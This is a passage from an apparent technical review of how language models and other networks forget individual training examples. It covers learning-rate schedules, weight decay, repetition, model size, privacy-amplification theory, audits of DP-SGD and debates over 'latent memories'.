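Momentum, the running average of past gradients, made no clear difference either. With the usual setting of 0.9, a gradient's weight in the average falls below 1% after 44 steps, too soon to affect a curve that lasts thousands of steps. A longer average might matter. Bordt and colleagues cite AdEMAMix, a training algorithm with a second momentum term. Its designers found that it slows the forgetting of past gradients.

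The model forgot pictures injected just after the cut much faster than normal. The speed should have been normal, because their own updates and the later ones were equally small. It returned to normal only for pictures injected about two epochs later. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the weights are less stable right after a cut.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a possible parallel in language models. As the learning rate fell during pretraining, sharpness increased, meaning that the loss rose more steeply when the weights moved away from their current values. The sharper checkpoints lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning at a fixed rate. In SmolLM, a small open language model, forgetting jumped exactly where the pretraining rate began to fall. If the ImageNet classifier also became sharper after the learning-rate cut, each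 later update would have changed the loss on the injected pictures more. This is a conjecture because the language-model experiments measured the loss of whole abilities rather than memory of individual examples, and sharpness alone does not explain why the ImageNet effect wore off within two epochs.

The size of later updates also matters when a developer fine-tunes a finished model. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a set loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. The models forgot the least English when the learning rate was high for English and low for Spanish. Once the Spanish rate was low enough, reducing it further only increased the number of training steps proportionally. This result also concerns a whole skill rather than individual examples, but it suggests that the fine-tuning rate should be reported with any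 decay curve for pretraining data.

The learning rate usually changes over a run, so its effect is hard to separate from that of training progress. The ImageNet classifier forgot pictures injected in epoch 20 sooner than those injected later, but injections between epochs 40 and 80 differed little. In the C4 language model, canaries planted 10% and 50% of the way through training gave similar results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that language models absorb new sequences most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. Spare capacity alone would put this peak at the start. They suggest that a model may first need to learn enough of the language to encode a text, and that the other data competing for its capacity also matters. They know of no theory that combines these factors to predict how much a model will memorise.

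### Weight decay

Bordt and colleagues work out how much of an old example's contribution to the weights is left after many steps of weight decay. In AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models, a step does this:

new weights = (1 − learning rate × decay coefficient) × old weights − learning rate × rescaled gradient

The rescaled gradient is the running average of recent gradients divided by a measure of their typical size. Once a step has added its gradient to the weights, each later step multiplies that contribution by the factor in the first bracket. The share left after many steps, which they call the cumulative weight decay, is the product of these factors:

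share left = (1 − rate at next step × decay) × (1 − rate at the step after × decay) × … × (1 − rate at last step × decay)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies an earlier update's contribution to the weights by 0.99997. The contribution halves after ln 2 / 0.00003 steps, or about 23,000, and falls to 1% after ln 100 / 0.00003 steps, or about 153,000. With batches of 4 million tokens, like those of OLMo-1B, 153,000 steps cover more than 600 billion tokens. If the learning rate varies, using its average over the period gives nearly the exact result.

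This calculation covers only the example's direct contribution. The example also changed the weights used to compute every later gradient, and those changes could in principle preserve information about it after the direct contribution is gone. Bordt and colleagues therefore tested how well the product predicts forgetting. They took the 124-million-weight model that had trained on 144 copies of each benchmark question and continued training it on clean text with four different decay coefficients.

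A larger weight decay coefficient made the model forget much faster. The plots had to cover 120 steps at the largest coefficient and 62,500 steps at 0.1. At all four settings, the gap in loss between planted and held-back questions shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

In a repeat of the experiment with no weight decay, the model still forgot most of what it had gained, but somewhat more slowly, especially for questions with 144 copies. A statistically significant accuracy advantage remained after five Chinchilla multiples of clean text, which had removed the whole advantage at a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Ordinary updates on other data therefore seem to cause most of the forgetting, while weight decay helps to remove what is left.

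Other experiments fit this account. Wei and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over each run and used a decay coefficient of 0.1. With these settings, the direct contribution of copies planted in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run should still have been about 35% to 53% of its original size at the end, but the final model had not memorised those texts.

The gap is larger in OLMo 2. The learning rates in the stage that Banaei and colleagues reran add up to about 0.9, so weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would leave more than 90% of any contribution. But the traces of documents inserted before update 4,000 fell to 21% of their peak, so almost all of that fading must have come from other updates.

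Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that models forget examples at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay. If so, anyone can estimate a minimum amount of forgetting from a published learning-rate schedule and decay coefficient, without training anything. They did this for two large models:

- For OLMo-7B, the product falls to about zero for updates from the first 40% of training, so the model has probably forgotten that data.
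- For Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, the same is true of the first 10%, assuming a decay coefficient of 0.1.

These estimates are heuristic. Bordt and colleagues tested the relationship on one small model with one kind of text, and they say it needs further experiments above 7 billion weights. The Llama estimate also depends on an assumed coefficient. The estimates don't imply that the models remember the rest of their data, because forgetting can happen much faster than weight decay. In the 124-million-weight model, the random starting weights had not completely decayed by the end of training, but the model had already lost its advantage on questions with 144 copies.

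*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also links stronger weight decay to weaker traces of the training data. It finds that the gap between a finished model's loss on unseen data and its lower loss on training data shrinks steadily as the weight decay coefficient rises. Because this gap is an average over the whole training set at the end of the run, it can't show whether the models forgot faster or memorised less in the first place.

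By contrast, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that switching off weight decay did not change how much language models forgot while training on 40 million tokens of Korean. That paper studies the loss of general abilities, and its training run was short. At its learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 would take about 69,000 steps to halve an earlier contribution to the weights. Training on 40 million tokens would take that many steps only if each batch had fewer than 600 tokens.

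### New data or the same data again

An earlier study, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show that forgetting stops. It took language models partway through training, trained them once on a held-out batch of text, and then returned to the normal training data. It measured the share of tokens in the batch for which the model's top prediction was correct. This share fell quickly at first, then levelled off at what the paper calls the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher in larger models, across sizes from 125 million to 13 billion weights.

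Bordt and colleagues found complete forgetting by their measure, even after 144 copies. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Tirumala and colleagues | Bordt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data after the exposure | The same 103 million tokens, over and over | New text throughout |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Measure | Share of tokens predicted correctly | Gap in loss and accuracy |
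| Comparison | None with a model that never saw the batch | Similar questions held back from training |

The missing comparison matters most for the effect of model size. Larger models predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unseen questions rose from 42% with 124 million weights to 52% with 1.6 billion. The baseline would therefore rise with model size even if every model had completely forgotten the batch.

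Some of the baseline is probably a real trace of the batch, though. When Tirumala and colleagues trained a model on the batch several times before moving on, its baseline rose by around a percentage point, and repeating one batch should not change the model's general ability.

Bordt and colleagues tested whether reusing data could leave a lasting trace. They repeated their contamination experiment, but after planting the questions they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The gap in loss between planted and held-back questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Everything else, including the weight decay and the held-back questions, was the same as before, so the repeated data must have caused the remaining gap.

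A likely reason is that the model learns the repeated text so well that its loss on that text becomes low, the gradients shrink, and the updates no longer disturb what remains of the planted questions. New text keeps producing errors, and the resulting updates overwrite old traces. With 124 million weights for 100 million tokens, the model had room to fit the text closely.

Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about dataset size. They note that earlier work on small datasets had found that models forget too slowly during continued training, and they recommend a training set large enough that thousands of steps pass between an example's last use and the model's release. Many steps are not enough by themselves, because fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs can take thousands of steps while giving the model little new text.

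Tirumala and colleagues' results also depend on the choice of measure. The share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly stayed flat, but its perplexity on the batch (a measure of average loss) kept rising. The model was assigning less and less probability to the right tokens without changing its top predictions. This could mean that it was still forgetting the batch, but repeated training on one dataset also tends to raise the loss on all other text, so a control model would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

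### Model size

The evidence on model size looks contradictory at first.

| Study | Models compared | Effect of more weights |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Image classifiers from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | Little, except that ResNet-101 forgot hard pictures more slowly |
| Tirumala and colleagues | Language models, 125 million to 13 billion weights | A higher forgetting baseline |
| Bordt and colleagues | OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | Forgetting takes more tokens, in proportion to size |
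| Wei and colleagues | Language models, 1 billion and 8 billion weights | Memorisation starts at fewer copies |

The image classifiers vary much less in size than the language models. ResNet-101 has about four times as many weights as ResNet-18, while Tirumala and colleagues' largest model is about a hundred times the size of their smallest. Jagielski and colleagues also suggest that their smallest network may have been big enough to memorise the planted pictures easily, in which case extra weights would add little. The language models are therefore better evidence of whether size matters for text, and their results all suggest that larger models retain more.

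It is less certain how many more tokens a larger model needs to forget. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, with 5.9 times the weights of OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens. If that rule held at every size, the number of tokens per weight would predict forgetting in any model. The 124-million-weight model forgot after five Chinchilla multiples, or 12.5 billion tokens, so a model with 70 billion weights would need 7 trillion. Nobody has tested the rule at that scale.

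Other results from the same paper suggest that tokens per weight is not the only factor. Bordt and colleagues trained four models on one Chinchilla multiple each, so all had the same number of tokens per weight, and scattered four copies of each planted question through the data. The advantage on planted questions was about 6 percentage points with 124 million weights, 11 with 350 million, and 16 with both 774 million and 1.6 billion. Larger models may gain more from each exposure, which would give them more to forget even if their forgetting curves fall at a predictable rate.

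Eichin and colleagues looked inside Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights and found a possible reason why larger models forget less. In larger models, updates from other data and from weight decay raised the loss on memorised text less. In the largest models, weight decay slightly lowered that loss on average. Their results match Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less, but contradict that group's finding that larger models memorise faster.

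A decay curve from a small model is likely to understate how long a larger model keeps traces of a training example, and scaling by the number of weights gives only a rough correction.

### Dilution

Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model memorised less in the longer of its two training runs, where the planted text was more dilute. The same 80 million planted tokens made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token run, an average of 17 planted texts per batch, and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token run, an average of 3.4 per batch.

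In the longer run, the model also trained for longer after each copy. If a text has 16 copies at random positions, the last one comes on average one seventeenth of the way from the end. That leaves about 2,800 updates after it in the shorter run (48,000 updates in total) and about 14,000 in the longer run (238,500 in total).

Weight decay also acts for more time in a longer run. With the learning rates Wei and colleagues used, it should shrink the direct contribution of the very first updates to about 35% of its original size by the end of the shorter run, and to about 0.5% by the end of the longer one.

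Wei and colleagues recommend dilution, or training on more data, as a general way to reduce memorisation, alongside removing duplicates. Dilution works only if the extra data doesn't contain more copies of the sensitive text. Doubling a web dataset may also double the number of times a widely copied page appears, which would leave that page's share of the data unchanged.

### Hard examples

The ImageNet classifier forgot hard pictures much more slowly than easy ones, and Jagielski and colleagues think hardness and repetition affect the speed of forgetting most.

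Hard examples stay detectable to a fixed attack for longer partly because their trace starts larger. A model can learn to classify an easy picture correctly from similar pictures, so training on the picture itself adds little. A hard picture has few similar pictures in the training data, so the model gets it right only by storing something specific to it. Dividing each curve by its own peak, as in the test for repeated examples, would show whether the traces of hard examples also fade at a slower rate.

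Models also memorise some details of a text more readily than others. Tirumala and colleagues found that a language model with 355 million weights memorised nouns, proper nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, which is a concern because personal information consists largely of names and numbers. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the models produced email addresses under every kind of prompt, but with a short prompt they got the occupation right less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies. These experiments measured what models learned, not how long they retained it. They still give a reason to score sensitive details separately, because an average over a whole document could hide a name or number that remains easy to detect.

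### Frequent and rare text

To find out why Pythia partly forgets repeated text between copies, Eichin and colleagues split the effect of an update on a sequence's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It is positive if the update helps the model predict the sequence, negative if it hurts, and zero if it makes no difference.

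Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 sequences from Pythia's training data. The final model could recite the sequences in two groups, one with more than five copies of each sequence and one with five or fewer. It could not recite those in the other two groups, which had similar numbers of copies. At each saved checkpoint, they simulated a training step and measured how it would affect each sequence.

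In the billion-weight model, a sequence's own update had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised text, about 0.25 for rare memorised text and about 0.18 for text the model could not recite. An exposure therefore lowered the loss more on sequences the model ended up memorising.

The effect of other data differed more sharply between frequent and rare memorised text. For frequent memorised text, updates from other data helped until about step 128, then hurt increasingly from step 256 until the end of training. Weight decay also hurt this text. The damage was concentrated in the lowest layers, where the model's predictions of memorised text were also most sensitive to change. For rare memorised text, the alignment with other data stayed near zero on average, and the alignment with weight decay approached zero in the second half of training.

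The rare memorised group contains only sequences that the final model could still recite, so it excludes any rare text that the model memorised and then forgot. It therefore doesn't show that models retain rare text better in general. The average document inserted once into OLMo 2 faded substantially, and an alignment close to zero at each step can still add up to a lot of forgetting over thousands of steps.

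The simulation is also only an approximation of Pythia's training. Pythia's developers did not publish the running averages that its training algorithm used, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the rescaling of the gradients. Their other data came from a batch near the end of Pythia's training set, not from the batches the model trained on at each checkpoint. To confirm the pattern, researchers could plant frequent and rare texts at random and follow all of them to the end of training, including the ones the model forgets.

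## Why traces fade, and cases where they do not

Later training can hide an example by shrinking the difference it made to the model, or by adding random variation that makes the remaining difference hard to recognise. Jagielski and colleagues propose the second as an explanation for forgetting. An attacker with a finished model usually doesn't know which batches followed the example. Each possible sequence of batches would have led to slightly different weights, so a small shift in the weights could come from the example or from chance.

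### Forgetting in a very simple model

Jagielski and colleagues prove that this uncertainty can cause forgetting in mean estimation, the task of estimating the average of a stream of data. The model is just its current estimate, θ, and its loss on an example x is the squared distance between the two. A training step with learning rate η, which must be below 0.5, gives

new θ = θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

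With η = 0.01, the new estimate is 98% old estimate and 2% new example.

The proof compares two runs that start from the same estimate. One takes a step on an example v and the other on −v. Both then take k steps on data drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data vary in each direction. The attacker sees one final estimate and has to say which run produced it.

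The first step leaves the two estimates 4ηv apart, and each later step multiplies the average gap by 1 − 2η:

gap after k steps = 4η(1 − 2η)^k × v

Meanwhile, the random examples spread out the possible results of each run. The latest example adds 4η²Σ to the variance, the one before it adds (1 − 2η)² times as much, and so on. Writing ρ for (1 − 2η)²,

variance after k steps = 4η²(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(k−1)) × Σ

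Rényi divergence measures how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart, and is zero if they are identical. It has an adjustable order, α, and higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under one distribution than the other. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, it equals α/2 times the squared gap between their means, measured relative to the covariance. Here that gives

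divergence = 2α × ρ^k / (1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1)) × v′Σ⁻¹v

The last factor says how unusual v is. In one dimension, it is the square of v's size in standard deviations of the data.

The sum under the fraction has k terms, and each is larger than ρ^k because ρ is less than 1. The fraction is therefore below 1/k, which gives the published bound:

divergence ≤ (2α / k) × v′Σ⁻¹v

At a fixed learning rate this bound is loose. The numerator shrinks by the same factor at every step while the sum in the denominator levels off, so the true decline is exponential. The difference is large even in a small example. Suppose η = 0.01 and v is five standard deviations in size. The best possible attack would then perform as follows, where 50% is what guessing would achieve.

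| Steps after v | Accuracy of the best attack | Accuracy if the divergence equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 55% | 69% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |

The 1/k rate is exact for a different schedule, in which the learning rate falls so that θ is always the average of the data so far. Every example then has the same weight, so v, as one of k + 1 examples, has weight 1/(k + 1). Changing only the learning-rate schedule can therefore replace exponential forgetting with a much slower decline.

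Forgetting fails when v points in a direction in which the other data do not vary at all. No random variation then hides the difference between training on v and training on −v, so even a tiny remainder of that difference identifies v. Jagielski and colleagues remark that "forgetting never happens" if v′Σ⁻¹v is zero, which looks like the wrong way round. The product is zero only if v is zero, in which case v and −v are the same example and there is nothing to detect at any point.

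The theorem assumes normally distributed data, which nobody can verify for a real dataset, so Jagielski and colleagues offer it as intuition. Uncertainty about the batches also can't fully explain why traces fade in large networks, because in the OLMo 2 experiment the control trained on almost the same batches in the same order, and the average trace still shrank to about a fifth of its peak.

### An attacker who knows the batch order

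Random batches protect an example only if the attacker doesn't know which batches were used. An attacker with the full training set and the batch order can rerun training with and without the example, then check which result matches the released model. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for mean estimation, this attack works however long training continues. The two runs have different estimates after the step that uses the example, and each later step multiplies the difference by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. This factor is never zero, so the difference never disappears.

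The proof assumes exact arithmetic. If two examples differ by 1 and η is 0.01, the estimates start 0.02 apart. After about 600 steps, the gap is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers near 1, so it would be undetectable at that precision. Neural networks may be easier to attack in this way because small differences between their weights can grow during training, as they did in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

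Jagielski and colleagues also tried the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but their paper describes the test inconsistently. The text reports a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and an attack that was still 97% accurate on examples from epoch 5 after 95 epochs of training, but the caption of the matching graph reports a neural network and perfect accuracy after 45 epochs. In both versions the attack barely weakened, while an attacker who did not know the batches did steadily worse. Jagielski and colleagues think small random differences in GPU calculations caused the 3% error rate reported in the text.

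This knowledge is sometimes available, as it was for the OLMo 2 run that Banaei and colleagues reconstructed.

### An outlier that settles the answer

An example can also leave a permanent trace when later data are random and unknown, if it changes which solution training reaches. Jagielski and colleagues built such a case with k-means, which divides data into k groups by placing k centres and assigning each point to the nearest one.

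The data are numbers in three clusters, around −1, 0.03 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The method can use only two centres, so it has to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. In the first stage it trains on ten points from each outer cluster. In one of the two conditions compared, it also trains on a single outlier, −0.01, from the middle cluster. In the second stage it trains on 100 new points from each of the three clusters.

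Without the outlier, the first stage puts the centres near −1 and 1, and the border between the groups is near 0. Most of the middle cluster lies to the right of that border, so the right-hand centre moves left towards those points. The border moves left with it until the whole cluster belongs to the right-hand group.

The outlier is slightly closer to −1 than to 1, so it joins the left-hand group and moves that group's centre from −1 to about −0.91. The border moves to about 0.045, and most of the middle cluster now lies to its left. The same process then runs in the other direction, and the middle cluster joins the left-hand group. More data from the three clusters only strengthens whichever grouping formed first.

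In 200 trials, an attacker who saw only the final grouping correctly judged whether the outlier had been in the data 97% of the time. The attacker's only errors were failures to detect the outlier when chance variation in the other points outweighed its effect.

This case depends on a non-convex loss, which can have several separate valleys where training gets stuck. The k-means loss has several, and so does the loss of a neural network. But Jagielski and colleagues chose the clusters and the outlier so that a small change could alter the result, and their attacks on real networks could not exploit such effects. They suggest that attacks that make better use of the path of training might detect early examples for longer than current measurements show.

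### A guarantee from added noise

The strongest formal result on forgetting replaces uncertainty about the data with deliberate noise. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, analyse training that makes one pass over n examples, one at a time, under these conditions:

- The loss on each example is convex, and its gradient is never longer than a limit L.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two models.
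- The learning rate is at most 2/β.
- Every step adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the gradient.
- The attacker sees only the final model.

Changing example number t then changes the distribution of the final model by at most

divergence ≤ 2αL² / (σ² × (n + 1 − t))

The bound for the first example is n times smaller than the bound for the last.

The proof tracks the distance between two runs that differ only in example t. Their gradients at the step that uses it differ by at most 2L, so the models end up at most 2ηL apart. With a convex, smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, no later step can push them further apart. The noise at each remaining step then has to hide only part of the gap. The privacy loss from hiding a gap is proportional to the square of its size, so hiding 1/100 of the gap at each of 100 steps loses 100 × (1/100)², or 1/100, as much privacy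 as hiding it all at once.

Suppose σ is twice L and δ is 0.00001. The standard conversion from Rényi divergence gives the last example an ε of about 5.3. An example with 99 steps after it has an ε of about 0.48, and one with 9,999 steps after it, about 0.05. The protection, measured by ε, therefore improves roughly with the square root of the number of later steps.

The data order can be public because only the noise has to stay secret, whereas an attacker who knows every batch could defeat the protection in the mean-estimation example. The noise also doesn't have to be added at every step. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) analyses a method that randomly alters the training objective once, after which the final model is fully determined. The method's privacy bound gets tighter as training continues.

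Ordinary training adds no noise, and its own randomness gives much weaker protection. *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of SGD* (2019) estimated the ε that random variation between training runs provides for logistic regression. The values ranged from 3.95 to 23.10 across four datasets. Even at the lowest value, an attack's true-positive rate could be up to about 50 times its false-positive rate.

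### Why convexity matters

A single formula covers both the mean-estimation result and Feldman and colleagues' bound, and it shows what changes for a neural network. It is one term of the analysis by Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*. Take two runs whose weights are a distance g apart, and let both take k steps on the same data, adding noise of variance s² at each step. Let c be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two models. Then

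divergence ≤ αg² / (2s² × (c^(−2) + c^(−4) + … + c^(−2k)))

| Kind of loss | Value of c | The bound as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere) | Below 1 | Falls exponentially |
| Convex | 1 | Falls as 1/k |
| Smooth but not convex | Above 1 | Falls at first, then levels off above zero |

Mean estimation is strongly convex, with c = 1 − 2η. If the random data are treated as the noise, the formula gives the exact divergence derived above. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proves the corresponding exponential improvement on Feldman and colleagues' guarantee for strongly convex losses.

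For a non-convex loss, the sum in the formula can't exceed 1/(c² − 1). If a step can stretch distances by 0.1%, c is 1.001 and the limit is about 500. The bound then improves for a few hundred steps, much as it would for a convex loss, but never falls below about 1/500 of its value after the first step. This method of proof therefore can't guarantee complete forgetting. That doesn't show that a trace remains, because c describes the worst possible step and the real leakage may be far below the bound.

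Several results cover non-convex losses, but they concern the privacy of the whole run rather than the fading of one old example. Chien and Li show that the total privacy loss stops growing after enough steps if training confines the weights to a bounded region, limits the length of each gradient and uses a loss whose gradients do not change too abruptly. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had already proved a similar result without the last condition. The guarantee is looser without convexity. According to *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025), the bound grows with the square of the region's diameter, whereas for convex losses it grows in proportion to the diameter.

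A developer can also force the guarantee to hold. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, shrink a trained model's weights to a maximum length C₀, then fine-tune it on the data it is allowed to keep. They cap each gradient at length C₁ and add noise at every step. The cap replaces convexity, because it limits how far apart one step can push two models whatever the loss looks like. For T steps with learning rate γ, the noise variance they need at each step is

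σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

More steps reduce the required noise only up to T = C₀/(γC₁). Beyond that, the extra distance the gradients could add outweighs the benefit. The guarantee also requires a lot of noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the total noise added to each weight has a standard deviation more than ten times C₀, the maximum length of the entire weight vector at the start. The fine-tuning has to repair the damage from this noise as it goes. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, and a version with weight decay reduces the dependence on C₀ exponentially.

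### Audits that see only the final model

The usual privacy analysis of DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. The analysis therefore doesn't count later training as protection for an earlier example, because the attacker has already seen the model just after it trained on that example. Most developers release only the final model, so the real leakage could be lower. Audits test this by planting an example and attacking only the final model.

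*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) found that whether an example's trace fades depends on how often training uses the example. The attacker chooses the planted example's gradient directly instead of planting a real image. This gradient has the maximum permitted length and acts on a single weight, and the attacker later checks how far that weight has moved. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary gradients are spread over so many weights that they barely move any one of them.

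When the push was applied at all 250 steps, the audit matched the theoretical guarantee, so hiding the earlier models gave no extra privacy. The pushes add up to 250 times one push, while the noise partly cancels and grows to only about 16 times one step's noise. The final weight therefore contains as much evidence as 250 separate checkpoints would.

Cebere and colleagues then kept the 250 pushes but spaced them 5 or 25 steps apart, in correspondingly longer runs. The theoretical guarantee stayed the same, but the audit result fell below it, and fell further when the pushes were rarer, because noise from the steps in between also accumulates. With a push at every 25th step, the total push is the same as in the first experiment, but the total noise is five times as large.

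The remaining gap could mean that the example gained privacy or that the attack was too weak. To find out, Cebere and colleagues studied an example used only at the first step and let the attacker design the loss as well. With this loss, later gradients take one of two opposite values, depending on which side of a threshold the weight falls, so the push from the first step affects all later steps. They ran this for 25 steps in a model with one weight.

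When batches were large relative to the noise, the audit still matched the guarantee, and the time since the example was used gave it no extra privacy. With small batches it gained some privacy, but the estimated ε levelled off above zero, whereas for a convex loss it would have kept falling. An example used once can therefore gain privacy where one used at every step does not, but no theorem can guarantee a complete gain, or any gain at all, for every non-convex loss.

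*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) reached the same negative conclusion with a different construction. The loss is designed so that the low-order digits of the model's single weight hold the latest update, and the high-order digits hold a running total of the evidence that the planted example was in the data. Each training step adds the evidence from the latest update to the total, then erases the update. Over 10,000 training runs, an attacker with only the final model did as well as the theory allows for one who has seen every checkpoint.

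No ordinary network trains on such a loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether the result extends to losses used in practice. The construction also needed a dataset of ten billion zeros, and training sampled the planted example repeatedly, so it is little evidence about a single exposure. Cebere and colleagues add that it implicitly assumes a large batch relative to the noise, so it does not cover the setting where they found a partial gain.

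Later work has not settled the question for ordinary networks. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) calls it unresolved, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists as a goal for future research tight audits that use real planted examples and only the final model. Annamalai notes that audits of the final model had come close to the theoretical limit when every training step used the whole dataset, which gives an example's trace no time to fade.

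*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret an audit that finds little. The paper adds a filter to DP-SGD that removes training examples with unusual scores, and proves that the formal guarantee stays the same. With the filter, the audited ε fell to nearly zero against a wide range of planted images, with little loss of accuracy. Either the filtered training leaks much less than the guarantee allows, or existing audits miss part of what it leaks. The same two explanations are possible when an audit finds no trace of an example used once, thousands of steps earlier.

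## Testing whether a forgotten example can be recovered

When a decay curve falls to chance, one attack can no longer detect the example in one set of weights. A stronger attack might still detect it. The weights might also hold information about the example that does not show in the model's current outputs but that further training or a small change to the weights could bring out. If so, a curve at chance is poor evidence that no trace of the example remains.

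Word-for-word tests are especially vulnerable to this problem because every token has to be right. If a model ranks the right next token first 99% of the time, independently at each position, it recites a 64-token passage about 53% of the time. At 98% per token, it recites the passage only about 27% of the time. Passages can therefore disappear from a model's output and return later, with no new exposure, while the trace behind them hardly changes. Researchers disagree about whether a returning passage shows that a single exposure left a lasting trace, or whether the model could have produced the passage anyway.

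### Passages that disappear and return

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that training examples can persist in a model after they seem forgotten. They took text from early in the training of Pythia 1B and of Amber-7B, another open language model with published data and frequent checkpoints. At each checkpoint they gave the model 32 tokens of a training sequence, let it generate the next 64, and counted the token edits needed to turn the output into the true text. Zero edits means the model reproduced the text exactly. This measure is less strict than an exact-match test, which treats a single extra token as forgetting.

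The researchers wanted informative sequences that the model had seen only once. To find informative ones, they compressed each sequence with zlib, a standard compression program, and kept those that shrank by less than 20%. To limit repeats, they used deduplicated training data and also reran the analysis without any sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example. They then followed the sequences through 12 Pythia checkpoints, from step 10,000 to step 43,000, and 26 Amber checkpoints.

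The average number of edits showed no trend in either model. Individual sequences moved towards the true text about as often as away from it. Their spread stayed constant over time, whereas a random walk would have made it grow steadily, and a statistical test rejected the random walk (p < 10⁻⁸). Duan and colleagues infer that some process in training pulls a memorised sequence back towards a stable state.

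At step 10,000, Pythia's recitals of some training sequences needed more than 50 edits to match the original text. At some point in the next 10,000 steps they needed fewer than 10, with no recorded exposure to the sequences in between. Duan and colleagues call these sequences latent memories. They suspected that later training affects such a sequence like random noise, so they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every weight of the step-10,000 model. They repeated this 200 times and kept the best recital of each sequence. For the latent sequences, the results matched those of the model at step 19,000.

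Adding noise to the model did not recover sequences that it had seen but never recited, or sequences that it had not yet seen in training. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures did not recover the latent sequences.

The latent sequences also had a much lower loss than both comparison groups, so Duan and colleagues propose using loss to detect them. They don't report the test's error rate or the number of latent sequences. The test is the same as the plain loss attack, so it can mistake predictable text for memorised text.

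The way the sequences were chosen is a bigger problem. A sequence counted as latent only if a later checkpoint reproduced it, so every latent sequence is a text that a slightly different model can produce. That alone might explain both the low loss and the response to noise. The unseen sequences did not have to pass the same filter. A fairer control would use texts that the model begins to reproduce before it trains on them. If noise made the model reproduce those texts too, exposure would not be the explanation.

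The flat average is weaker evidence than it looks. The model never came close to reciting the vast majority of the sequences, so the average would stay flat whether or not the few memorised ones faded. The edit count must also fall between 0 and 64, so its spread could not have kept growing as a random walk's does.

### Predictable text and hidden copies

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that word-for-word memorisation after one exposure is probably an illusion. They sampled a million sequences from Pythia's deduplicated training data and found about 9,000 that Pythia 6.9B could continue correctly for at least 32 tokens. They estimated how common 2,500 of these were by searching about 10 million training sequences. They found that 94% occurred at least once per 5 million sequences, which means at least about 20 copies in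 the full dataset of 98 million, even after deduplication.

Huang and colleagues then read the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Program code whose variable names are already in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that occurs elsewhere with different spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | A numbered table that the model only has to continue |
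| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations spelled out one after another |

In these cases, either the search for exact matches had missed copies of the sequence, or a checkpoint from before the model trained on it could already produce it or something close to it.

This objection could apply to the examples that Duan and colleagues print. Two of them look like standard notices that recur with small changes. One is an automatic message that directs Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu help channel, and the other is a website disclaimer. Pythia's version of the Ubuntu message changed from one wording at step 10,000 to a different, equally fluent one at step 19,000, as it might if the model had trained on several versions. A filter for shared runs of 30 tokens misses copies that differ every few words. The zlib measure detects repetition within a sequence but not across the dataset, so a notice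 that appears on thousands of websites can still count as complex.

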